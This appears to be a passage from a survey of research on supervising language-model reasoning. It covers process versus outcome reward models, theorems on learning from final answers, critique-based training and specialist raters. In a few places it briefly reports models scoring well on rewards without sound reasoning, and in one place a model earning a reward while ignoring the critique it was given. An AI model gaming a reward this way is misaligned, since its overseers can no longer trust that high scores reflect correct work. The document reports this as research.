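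The process reward model (PRM) outperformed the outcome reward model (ORM) at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices got slightly worse with more candidates, while the PRM's choices from the same candidates did not. The ORM's decline is an instance of over-optimisation, since a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly.

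The PRM's advantage carried over to exams published after the model's initial training data had been compiled. On 234 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, the ORM's 63.8%, and a vote for the most common answer 61.3%. The ORM's small lead over the vote came entirely from the American Mathematics Competitions questions. On the calculus exam, the ORM scored 68.9%, the vote 80.0% and the PRM 86.7%.

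A program graded all these choices by their final answers, so the 78.2% measures how often the PRM chose a solution with the right answer, whether or not its reasoning was sound. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues did not report a rate of wrong steps. They do show that the PRM can miss mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, then Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of one colour, and returning either one makes the contents match. The PRM accepted a solution that counted only one of these balls and gave 1/6 instead of 1/3.

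### Isolating the value of a step label

Lightman and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their large-scale comparison. First, the training sets differed. The ORM trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions to each problem, a set about ten times as large as the PRM's. The PRM trained mostly on wrong solutions that looked convincing, which the researchers had chosen to get more out of the contractors' time. Second, some of the ORM's labels were false, because an answer check marks a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Either weakness could have affected the result.

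Repeating the work under controlled conditions with human labellers would have cost too much. Lightman and colleagues instead used the large PRM as a stand-in expert to label solutions for much smaller reward models. They gave the same solutions three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it judged wrong;
- a single label for the whole solution, "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step;
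- a single label from the answer check.

The small reward models then chose among 500 solutions to each test problem. Those trained on step labels did best at every training size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Among the models trained on one label per solution, those that learned from the large PRM's labels clearly beat those that learned from the answer check.

This is the best evidence of the period that detailed feedback helps. The large PRM was the judge in both cases, so step labels and whole-solution verdicts differ only in whether the label locates the mistake. The PRM's verdicts have a separate advantage over the answer check because the PRM can reject a right answer with bad reasoning. But the judge was a model with errors of its own, and the measure of success was still the final answer.

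Lightman and colleagues explain the benefit of step labels by credit assignment, which means working out which part of a long attempt caused its success or failure. An ORM is trained only on whether each solution is right or wrong, so locating the mistakes requires comparing many solutions. This is hardest on difficult problems, where nearly every attempt fails. If a model fails 95% of the time, a label marking another attempt as a failure provides −log₂(0.95), or about 0.07 bits of information. If that attempt has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, a label giving its position provides log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, some 45 times as much.

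The two experiments may have reached different results because they compared different amounts of supervision. In the small-scale results, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison that Uesato and colleagues had made. Process supervision performed better when the amounts were equal.

Neither experiment shows that a large supply of step labels makes a better reward for reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues trained with both kinds of reward model and found no advantage for the PRM, but they had few step labels. Lightman and colleagues had plenty but did not use them for reinforcement learning.

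### Learning to judge steps from answers alone

Developers have since shown that training on final answers alone can substantially improve a model. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning became increasingly important in training language models after DeepSeek-R1's success.

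Judging each step is expensive when people provide the labels. The usual automatic substitute has a model continue from a given step many times and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This takes a great deal of computation. A model can also recover from a false step, so a high score doesn't prove that the step is correct.

Results on ProcessBench suggest that the source of the labels matters a lot. The benchmark tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none. Fan and colleagues report results for two PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on labels from automatic continuations scored 28.9. The gap is large, although the training sets also differed in other ways.

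Fan and colleagues tried to get step judgements without either kind of step label. Their method, TIPS, trains a verifier rather than a model that solves problems. The verifier takes a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the solution is right. The reward is 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't, regardless of the step marks.

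The verifier produces several such responses for each solution. Training then makes the responses with above-average reward for that group more likely, including all the reasoning and step marks in them. Training therefore reinforces careful checking of the steps if it leads to better final verdicts.

Training with TIPS on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 60.3 to 85.2. It scored higher than every other trained PRM in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters (78.3), and higher than GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), which were only prompted. OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9. The result doesn't show that answer labels are better than human step labels, because the PRM trained on PRM800K used an older model and gave its scores without reasoning first. A fair test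 would train the same reasoning verifier on each kind of label.

The improvement depended largely on written reasoning. Fan and colleagues found that the training improved a related model's step judgements by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it output them directly.

After the training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was better at finding mistakes but only slightly better at choosing correct answers. When it picked the best of eight solutions to problems from five benchmarks, it chose a correct one 72.8% of the time before the training and 73.3% after. Perfect choices would have scored 78.1%. The training would therefore help a developer a lot with finding where an argument fails, but only a little with getting right answers.

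Fan and colleagues also explain when the method should work. They prove a lower bound on how much the verifier's written reasoning reveals about which steps are correct, measured in bits:

information about the steps ≥ H(D) − h(e) − H(D | steps)

D is whether the solution is right, and H(D) is the uncertainty about D before the verifier reasons. The error rate of the verifier's final verdicts is e, and h(e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability e. H(D | steps) is the uncertainty about D that would remain once the correct steps are known. Suppose the solution is initially equally likely to be right or wrong, so H(D) is 1 bit, and H(D | steps) is 0.1 bits. If e is 5%, the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about which steps are correct. If e is 20%, the minimum drops to 0.18 bits.

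The last term is small in mathematics, where sound steps nearly always lead to a right answer. It's larger for agents (models that use tools over many turns), because an agent can fail by omitting an action or searching in the wrong place without taking a clearly invalid step. On a benchmark of agent tasks, TIPS raised average accuracy at finding the first mistake by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, and one model got worse on one of the four task sets.

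The method can also fail in mathematics. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker reasoner, its final verdicts kept improving but its step judgements peaked early and then got worse. It seems to have learned to detect wrong solutions without finding the mistake. Fan and colleagues found that it helped to stop training once the verdicts levelled off and the responses grew shorter, which can be checked without step labels.

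### Two theorems about answer labels

The experiments leave open whether answer labels carry enough information in principle. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that outcome supervision isn't much harder than process supervision under certain conditions. They describe a solution as H steps through a series of states, with a reward for each step. Process data lists every reward, while outcome data lists only their sum.

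Their method searches for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. A developer can then use the rule in place of step labels. With high probability, its error in predicting the average total reward of a new model is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(N/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of solutions with known totals, N is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed by eight, which is a large increase but much slower than exponential growth.

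The important quantity is C, which measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and steps, of how often the new model takes a step in a state to how often the model that produced the data did. Suppose a task has twenty steps with two options each, the old model chose at random, and the new one always takes the same option. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, the new model takes each of its steps twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But it follows its full twenty-step path about a million times as often. Earlier analyses had suggested that the amount of data outcome supervision needs grows with this much larger ratio for whole paths, but Jia and colleagues show that it grows with C instead.

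Fitting a rule to the total scores of solutions can reveal errors in how it values individual steps, because many solutions pass through the same state. If what happens next depends only on that state, the data contains solutions with similar beginnings and different endings, and others with different beginnings and similar endings. A rule that values an early step too highly and a later one too little may get the total right for one solution, but it will get the total wrong for another and so fit the data poorly.

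Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference ratings. If raters' choices between whole solutions follow the Bradley–Terry formula, those choices are enough to recover step rewards. Zhao and colleagues' impossibility result is compatible with this because it concerns rankings without that assumption. However, the error bound grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because raters who almost always choose the better of two solutions reveal little about how much better it is.

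Language models fit the conditions badly. When a model writes one token at a time, the state is the entire text so far, so two solutions never reach the same state once they differ. C then becomes about as large as the ratio for whole paths, a limitation that Jia and colleagues acknowledge for direct preference optimisation. Their guarantee is useful for written arguments only if partial solutions with different wording can count as the same state.

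Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, does group partial solutions by their meaning, and finds a barrier. Suppose someone wants to know whether step t of an H-step argument is sound and has only records of whether the final answers were right. The two possibilities, sound and unsound, lead to different situations just after step t. Let Δ² measure how distinguishable those situations are. Each later step blurs the difference, leaving at most a fraction η of it. The number of outcomes needed to decide with total error ε is then at least

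n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps that remain. For example, if a chain has only two states, "on track" and "off track", and each step has a 5% chance of switching the argument to the other state, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81. After twenty steps, less than 1.5% of the original difference is left, because some bad starts have recovered and some good ones have gone wrong.

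Solving the formula for the number of steps gives a critical horizon of roughly ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η), beyond which n outcomes are too few to show whether a step was sound. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η = 0.9 and 32 if η = 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps, even when η = 0.9. Generating many continuations from the same point doesn't help much either, because they tend to share errors. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, any number of them is worth at most five independent ones.

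Each intermediate check restarts the count of steps toward the horizon, which is the longest stretch one check can cover. If every step loses information at the same rate, it is best to space the checks evenly. With a horizon of 110 steps, a 300-step argument needs at least two intermediate checks as well as one at the end, so even an argument this long doesn't require judging every step.

### Why the theorems disagree

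Emadi attributes the difference to coverage. Jia and colleagues' guarantee is useful when the coverage coefficient C stays moderate, but in Emadi's setting C grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Jia and colleagues add up the step rewards, so an argument with 99 good steps out of 100 can be nearly perfect, while Emadi is concerned with arguments that one bad step makes invalid. If each step is independently right 99% of the time, a 100-step argument has 99 correct steps on average, but only a 37% chance of being valid throughout. Lightman and colleagues follow this stricter standard by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Jia and colleagues' framework could represent it by giving the whole reward at the last step, but the step rewards would then not show whether the earlier steps were valid.

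The goals also differ. Jia and colleagues want a model that earns a high total reward, while Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was sound. An early mistake that has almost no effect on the final answer is very hard to detect from final answers, and a model that keeps making it loses almost no reward when a program grades those answers. This difficulty matters most to someone who needs the argument itself to be right.

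It is uncertain whether the barrier affected the early experiments. PRM800K's solutions, with about eleven labels each, are short compared with a horizon of 32 or 110 steps. But Lightman and colleagues' ORM was trained on only 100 solutions to each problem. If η is 0.7 and Δ² is 0.1, the horizon is about six steps when only those 100 solutions are relevant, and about 33 when what the ORM learns on one problem carries over to all 12,000. Nobody knows the true values for these solutions, so we can't use the theory to determine whether the ORM lacked information or used it badly.

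Emadi's bound also assumes that the learner can read the steps but has only the outcomes to indicate which steps are valid. A language model trained on a lot of mathematics can often recognise a valid step already, which probably explains how Uesato and colleagues' ORM and Fan and colleagues' verifier came to judge steps after training on answers alone. In fields where the model's knowledge is unreliable, experts' step judgements would be harder to replace.

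## Does a written critique teach more than a score or a ranking?

A step label marks where an argument fails, while a written critique can also explain why it fails and suggest a replacement for the faulty step. But training only adjusts a model's numerical parameters, so a developer who collects critiques has to choose how to use the text to adjust them.

Developers can use written critiques in training in four main ways. They can train the model on answers it has revised using the critique, have a reward model read the critique before scoring, use the model with the critique in its input as a teacher for the same model without it, or train the model to write critiques itself. In most of the experiments, language models wrote the critiques, often with the correct solution in their input.

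### Training on revised answers

In the simplest method, the critique is used only to produce a better answer for the model to imitate. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes this method. A person writes feedback on the model's first answer. A language model receives the question, the answer and the feedback and writes several revisions, and a separately prompted model selects the one that best follows the feedback. The developer then fine-tunes the original model (trains it further on examples) to produce the chosen revision from the question alone.

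For the five-step argument about the infinite sum, the model receives its own argument and the mathematician's critique, which gives a counterexample and suggests comparing the terms with larger fractions. The model writes a new proof using that comparison, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to produce this proof when given the same question. The training pair leaves out the critique and the old argument, so unless the new proof mentions the counterexample, the model never trains on the fact that shrinking terms aren't enough. Fine-tuning makes the false step 3 less likely only indirectly, by making the new proof more likely.

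Scheurer and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 training posts, one annotator chose the better of two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote their own summary. Few experiments collect a preference rating, a critique and an example answer from the same person on the same material. Collecting the data and evaluating the results cost $40,000.

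The trained model's summaries improved steadily with more feedback, and training on the revisions worked as well as or better than training on the annotators' own summaries. The best results came from using critiques and ratings together. The model trained on revisions wrote 64 summaries of each text, and a reward model fitted to preference ratings picked one. Human judges preferred these picks to the human-written summaries about 50.8% of the time. So the critiques didn't make the ratings redundant, at least for summaries, which require little argument.

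The method needs a model that can follow the feedback. In a preliminary test, Scheurer and colleagues told versions of GPT-3 to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The version with 175 billion parameters got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion only 8.2%. That limit applied to the models of the time, and more recent experiments train much smaller models on critiques. Selecting the best revision was also hard. Human judges preferred the model's choice to a random revision 56% of the time, but preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time.

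### Reward models that read a critique

A reward model can also take critiques as input. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) used 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers that human annotators had compared. A language model wrote a short critique of each answer without seeing the other answer or the annotator's choice. The reward model then learned to score each answer together with its critique, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that requires a wider gap between the two scores when the annotator's preference was stronger.

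Good critiques helped most on reasoning. On the reasoning and coding pairs of RewardBench, a test of reward models, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the accuracy of a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 54.5% to 75.0%, and that of one built on a larger Cohere model from 71.8% to 85.3%. Critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model lowered the Llama 2 reward model's accuracy to 43.1%. A third reward model, built on a version of the Cohere model already trained on many preferences, scored 90.3% without critiques, and none of the six critics improved that score.

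Ye and colleagues estimate that one high-quality critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques outscored one trained on 40 times as many pairs (200,000) without critiques. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 without critiques, or 18 times as many.

The ratio reflects more than what the reward model learned from critiques, because GPT-4 Turbo also wrote critiques of the test answers. The reward model had these critiques while scoring, and the model it was compared with did not. The advantage also shrank as the data grew. With 200,000 pairs, a reward model trained with Command R+'s critiques did about as well as one trained without them. Ye and colleagues did not train a language model with any of these reward models.

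*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a reward model that learned from critiques written by people with one that learned from outcomes alone. Each provided the reward for training the same 7-billion-parameter model. Four language models judged the results on a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the model trained with the critique-based reward won 52.3% of the time on average, a lead of 12.9 percentage points. It also wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain the preference. The judges recorded which answer they preferred, but a preferred answer can still rest on bad reasoning.

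### The model as its own teacher

A more obvious approach is to put the critique into the conversation, let the model try again and reward both attempts. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this improves the second attempt but hardly changes the first. The model learns to respond to criticism, which is little use to someone who asks once and has no critic. It can even earn the reward while ignoring the critique.

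Their remedy is self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's output, and here both are the same model. With the critique in its input it acts as the teacher, and without it as the student. The model makes a first attempt, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then changes the probability of that revision given only the original question, in proportion to

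A = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, so their average reward is 0.25. A correct revision has an advantage (A) of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. Fine-tuning only on the successful revisions, much as Scheurer and colleagues' method does, worked less well because the model then learned nothing from the failures.

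The choice of average matters. Many reinforcement learning methods would compare each revision's score with the average for its group. If a critique is so helpful that 95% of revisions are right, all eight revisions in a group will be right 66% of the time. Every score then equals the average, so the model would often learn nothing from the best critiques.

Training on the teacher's revision is also difficult because the student would rarely have written it. The exact statistical correction multiplies the update by the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's at every token. If the student gives each of 500 tokens 98% of the teacher's probability, the product of the ratios is about 0.00004. These products vary so widely that they made training unstable, and Song and colleagues got better results by leaving out the correction and accepting some bias.

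Even here, whether the critique has any effect depends on the reward. In the five-step argument, "finite" matches the answer key, so an answer check gives the flawed attempt a reward of 1. If the other first attempts also end in "finite", A is zero for a sound revision, and the mathematician's critique changes nothing. To benefit from the critique, the developer needs a reward based on grading the proof.

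Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critique of its own attempt. This provides detailed feedback on failed attempts, and the model can later criticise its own drafts when no outside critique is available. On logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, both methods outperformed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers a question several times and training favours the answers that beat the group's average reward.

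### Pointing to the error and explaining it

GRPO provides no training signal from a question if every attempt in the group is wrong, because no attempt scores above the average. A reference solution might provide one. The developer can add the solution to the model's input and have the model recompute the probability of each token in its failed attempt, without writing anything new. If the probability of "finite" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the solution is included, its log-probability changes by log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and training can make the model less likely to use that word.

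Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether such changes are concentrated where the reasoning goes wrong. They collected failed solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems and used language models to mark and confirm the errors. For each solution, they measured how much the change just after the first error differed from the usual change after sound sentences. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, saw the reference solution, the difference was close to zero, between −0.17 and +0.14 standard deviations. When it saw a critique by GPT-5.2 instead, the difference was between +0.75 and +0.99.

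GPT-5.2 had worked from the same reference solution, so its critique did not draw on a better answer key. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error is a search problem. A model that writes a critique compares the attempt with the solution to find where they differ, which a model that only assigns probabilities does not do. A stronger critic is also better at this search. GPT-5.2's critiques identified a location within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57–67% of the failed solutions, compared with only 18–21% for Qwen3-1.7B's critiques of its own work.

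Each critique quoted the faulty passage and explained why it was wrong. Removing the explanation barely affected whether the model reacted in the right place, but on the logic puzzles it weakened the push away from the wrong text from −0.62 to −0.16. The quotation works roughly like a step label, marking where the error is, so this is direct evidence that an explanation adds something beyond the location. When given the whole critique, the model also became more likely to follow an error with a word such as "Wait" or "But", which did not happen when it was given only the solution.

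Those measurements describe the training signal but don't show what a model learns from it. To test that, Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each islander always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out who lies. The training puzzles had four to eight islanders, and the test included 300 harder ones with nine to eleven.

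| Training | Accuracy on the harder puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 56.4% |
| GRPO with reference solutions | 56.7% |
| GRPO with reference solutions and the model's own critiques | 59.3% |
| GRPO with reference solutions and critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |

Training with critiques beat GRPO alone but did no better than training with reference solutions. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurements, in which reference solutions produced almost no useful signal at the errors. The training used a more elaborate version that contrasts a right hint with a wrong one, which may explain some of the difference. Critiques and solutions together did best, but the gain over solutions alone was 3.9 points, or about a dozen of the 300 puzzles. The model's own critiques were nearly as useful as GPT-5 mini's and added only 6% to the training time.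 All the critics saw the correct derivation, so these results don't show that a model can correct itself unaided.

In a smaller pilot, Maniparambil and colleagues chose four 16-person puzzles that Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed to solve in 64 attempts. With GRPO alone, the model solved one of them by chance during training. With its own critiques added, the model solved two of the remaining three. The researchers ran each version once, so the pilot shows only that critiques can provide a signal where an answer check gives none.

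### Learning to write the critique

The last method, critique fine-tuning, trains a model to write critiques instead of using them. Wang, Yue and Chen proposed it in 2025. The model receives a question and a possibly flawed answer, and learns to critique that answer rather than imitate a correct one. Learning to explain mistakes is meant to make the model less likely to make them.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, applied a similar idea to agents that handle airline and retail customers or shop on a simulated website. The stand-in expert was Gemma 4 31B, a language model that could see the correct actions and the grading criteria. It wrote a critique and a correction for each of the agent's wrong actions. The input of each training example included the wrong action and a message saying that it was wrong, and the agent was trained to write the critique followed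 by the correction. After training, the agent worked without criticising itself.

The comparison is unusually well controlled because every version used the same attempts and the same expert's annotations. The versions differed only in the text the agent learned to produce after a mistake, except that the ordinary method also removed the mistake from the input. The figures below are average success rates for four agents.

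| Training after a mistake | Customer service | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 45.0% | 40.7% |
| Corrected action, mistake removed | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Corrected action, mistake kept | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Critique only | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Critique and corrected action | 57.1% | 62.0% |

Agents that learned only to explain their mistakes did better than agents that learned only the right action, in all eight combinations of agent and task. Explanations may carry over better to new situations because a critique identifies the broken rule, which may also apply to the next customer's case. Adding critiques to corrections beat the ordinary method by an average of 8.4 points, or 5.6 without one agent's 27.3-point gain on web shopping.

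On customer service, imitating the expert's full conversations worked slightly better than critiques for two of the three smaller agents. On web shopping, this imitation reduced success to below 20%, because the agents copied the expert's searching but tended to run out of turns before buying anything.

A developer can train the critic too. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a critic model read an agent's attempt and its score and write several diagnoses. The agent then tries again with each diagnosis. The critic earns

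reward = ln( (1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η) )

where s₀ and s₁ are the agent's scores before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is a small constant. If η is 0.01, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.61, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.06. Training therefore favours critiques that find the last subtle faults in a good attempt.

This method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of agent tasks to 77.9, compared with 70.6 for GRPO with the same training budget. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 79.0 and 74.1. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the content of the critiques and how much came from having a second attempt. Li and colleagues also argue that a fixed critic becomes less useful as the agent improves and makes different mistakes.

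### When the text adds something

Few experiments keep the same critic and change only the form of its judgement, so it is hard to tell whether the information lost in turning a critique into a score would have helped. Ye and colleagues' results come close to such a comparison. When they asked Command R+ to score answers from 0 to 10, it gave the better answer a higher score in only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs. Writing a critique before the score raised this to 36.9%. Ties counted as failures, which probably explains why the first figure was so far below chance.

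When a trained reward model read Command R+'s critiques instead, its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 69.9% with one base model and from 71.8% to 81.4% with another. The critiques evidently contained distinctions that the critic's own scores did not reflect. A finer scoring scale has limited benefit. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.1 as a stand-in expert on short stories, and the model's repeated scores for a story have a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100, so two stories five points apart could easily swap order when graded again.

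Ye and colleagues found that a score or a ranking works about as well as a written critique when there is plenty of it, or when the model receiving the critique already judges well. Maniparambil and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati in which asking GPT-4 to try again helped with graph colouring (giving linked points different colours), but the content of the critique made little difference.

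In Zeng and colleagues' customer-service training, the critic's knowledge of what the task required mattered more than detailed instructions on how to criticise. When they hid the correct actions and grading criteria from their stand-in expert and repeated the training, average success fell by 7.5 points, and two of the three agents did worse than agents trained only on corrected actions from the informed expert.

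The comparisons with GRPO are harder to interpret because Maniparambil and colleagues' critics saw a full solution, while GRPO received only a verdict on the final answer. The critique arm therefore had more information as well as a different format. Their comparison with reference solutions is fairer on this point, and critiques alone had no advantage in it. Tayal and colleagues conclude in a 2026 survey that it remains unclear when verbal feedback makes training more efficient or produces a better model.

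So far, the evidence for written critiques is strongest when the critic knows something the model doesn't and the training method can use the explanation. A human specialist may well have such knowledge, but none of these experiments tested critiques from one.

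## Do specialists judge reasoning better than other raters, and do they agree?

Most critics in the experiments above were language models, or contractors who had passed a screening test. Replacing them with specialists makes sense only if specialists judge the same work differently and agree with one another often enough for a model to learn from them. Several studies have compared specialists with lay raters on the same material, but much less is known about what a model learns from each group.

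### Specialists and lay raters on the same work

In medicine, lay raters struggle to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 answered 150 questions from a telemedicine site. The researchers used four physicians' ratings to class 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. Members of the public then judged a selection of these and of doctors' answers, without knowing the source of each. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. A reward model trained on those judgments would receive only a weak signal about accuracy.

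The physicians were also biased. Those who set the accuracy labels knew that the answers came from an AI system. Three of them also rated the doctors' answers, and they gave the AI answers significantly lower marks than the doctors' answers. Six physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their label.

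Picking the better of two answers may take less expertise than finding the errors in them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. The expert also found them in 17.1% of the physicians' answers, three times as often as the beginner. The evaluators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.943 for preferences and 0.486 for factual errors.

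For a preference rating, the beginner would have served as well as the expert, though the choice was easy. The advanced evaluator found fewer errors in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did, so differences in the error counts may reflect the three individuals more than their levels of training.

In one study of creative writing, expert and general readers had opposite preferences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of 28 readers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups chose between short passages by MFA-trained writers and passages by language models, all imitating well-known authors. On writing quality, the MFA-trained readers chose the AI passage in about 27% of pairs and the general readers in about 57%. These percentages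 are derived from the odds ratios in favour of the AI passage, which were 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds.

The gap narrowed once the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI passages, in 58% and 70% of pairs. Before fine-tuning, the MFA-trained readers had marked down passages that an AI-detection program could recognise, partly because of their clichés, while the general readers hardly did. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), took majority votes within each group and found that the gap in quality judgements fell from 38.7 percentage points before fine-tuning to 6.7 after. Specialists therefore add more when the model still makes mistakes that only they notice. The MFA-trained readers had also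 written the human passages (though nobody judged their own), so some of the original gap could come from their shared taste.

On simpler labelling tasks, specialists may add very little. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares subject experts, attentive non-experts, crowd workers and language models on the same texts. On texts the models labelled consistently, the experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, and the non-experts agreed about as often. On harder texts, agreement fell substantially, including among the experts. Across three earlier studies, non-experts disagreed with the original expert label no more than they disagreed with one another.

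No published study seems to have asked specialists and lay people to judge the same legal texts or mathematical proofs. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice. But no lawyers rated the same texts, so the result doesn't show whether the lay people chose badly.

### Does specialist feedback train a better model?

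No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same model once on specialists' feedback and once on lay raters' feedback and compares the results. This is the largest gap in the evidence for paying specialists. The closest available comparison is between specialist review and no human review.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of step-by-step medical reasoning. Language models took sound chains of reasoning and inserted errors, such as a missing safety check or an invented test result. Software recorded which steps had changed and proposed labels for them. Then 86 practising physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the reasoning and labels, and corrected them where necessary. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) on the reviewed labels and another on unreviewed ones. The figures below are averages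 of three training runs.

| Training labels | Wrong steps found | Right steps accepted in flawed chains | Sound chains with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by physicians | 76.7% | 94.3% | 2.1% |
| Not reviewed | 70.1% | 96.3% | 5.6% |

Training on labels that physicians had reviewed helped the PRM find more errors and raise fewer false alarms on sound reasoning, but it also made the PRM reject slightly more of the correct steps in flawed chains. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the test labels had gone through the same review, and a PRM trained on reviewed labels would match them better even where the physicians' corrections were mistaken. The experiment also does not show whether the review required physicians, since medical students or careful lay readers might have caught many of the same errors.

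Zheng and colleagues did not train a model to write medical arguments either. They used the PRM to weight the votes when a model answered each question 64 times, which raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points over a plain majority vote. When the PRM chose the answer alone, it did worse than the plain vote in five of six tests.

The results make a better case for labels from the right field. The best mathematical PRM tested on clinical reasoning found only 31.7% of the wrong steps. A PRM trained on mathematics will miss most diagnostic errors, whoever supplies its labels.

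### What kappa measures

On solutions with right answers, Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed often but had a low Cohen's kappa, because most of the solutions were sound. To see how the correction for chance works, suppose experts A and B each label the same 100 steps:

| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A: incorrect | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

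They agree on 90 steps. If each had handed out the same number of labels at random, both would have said "correct" on 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, of steps and "incorrect" on 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. Chance alone would give 74.5% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the experts filled:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

If each expert instead marks 50 of the 100 steps as incorrect and they still agree on 90, chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. Kappas from two sets of steps are therefore comparable only if errors are about equally common in both.

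### How often specialists agree

Specialists agree with one another more than lay raters do, at least on matters of style and tone. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a kappa of 0.41 for MFA-trained readers' first judgements of writing quality and 0.08 for general readers'. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated how well replies to distressed users soothed them, reframed the problem or endorsed what the users had said. The experts' kappas were 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. On a related measure, the corresponding kappas for pairs of lay raters were 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08.

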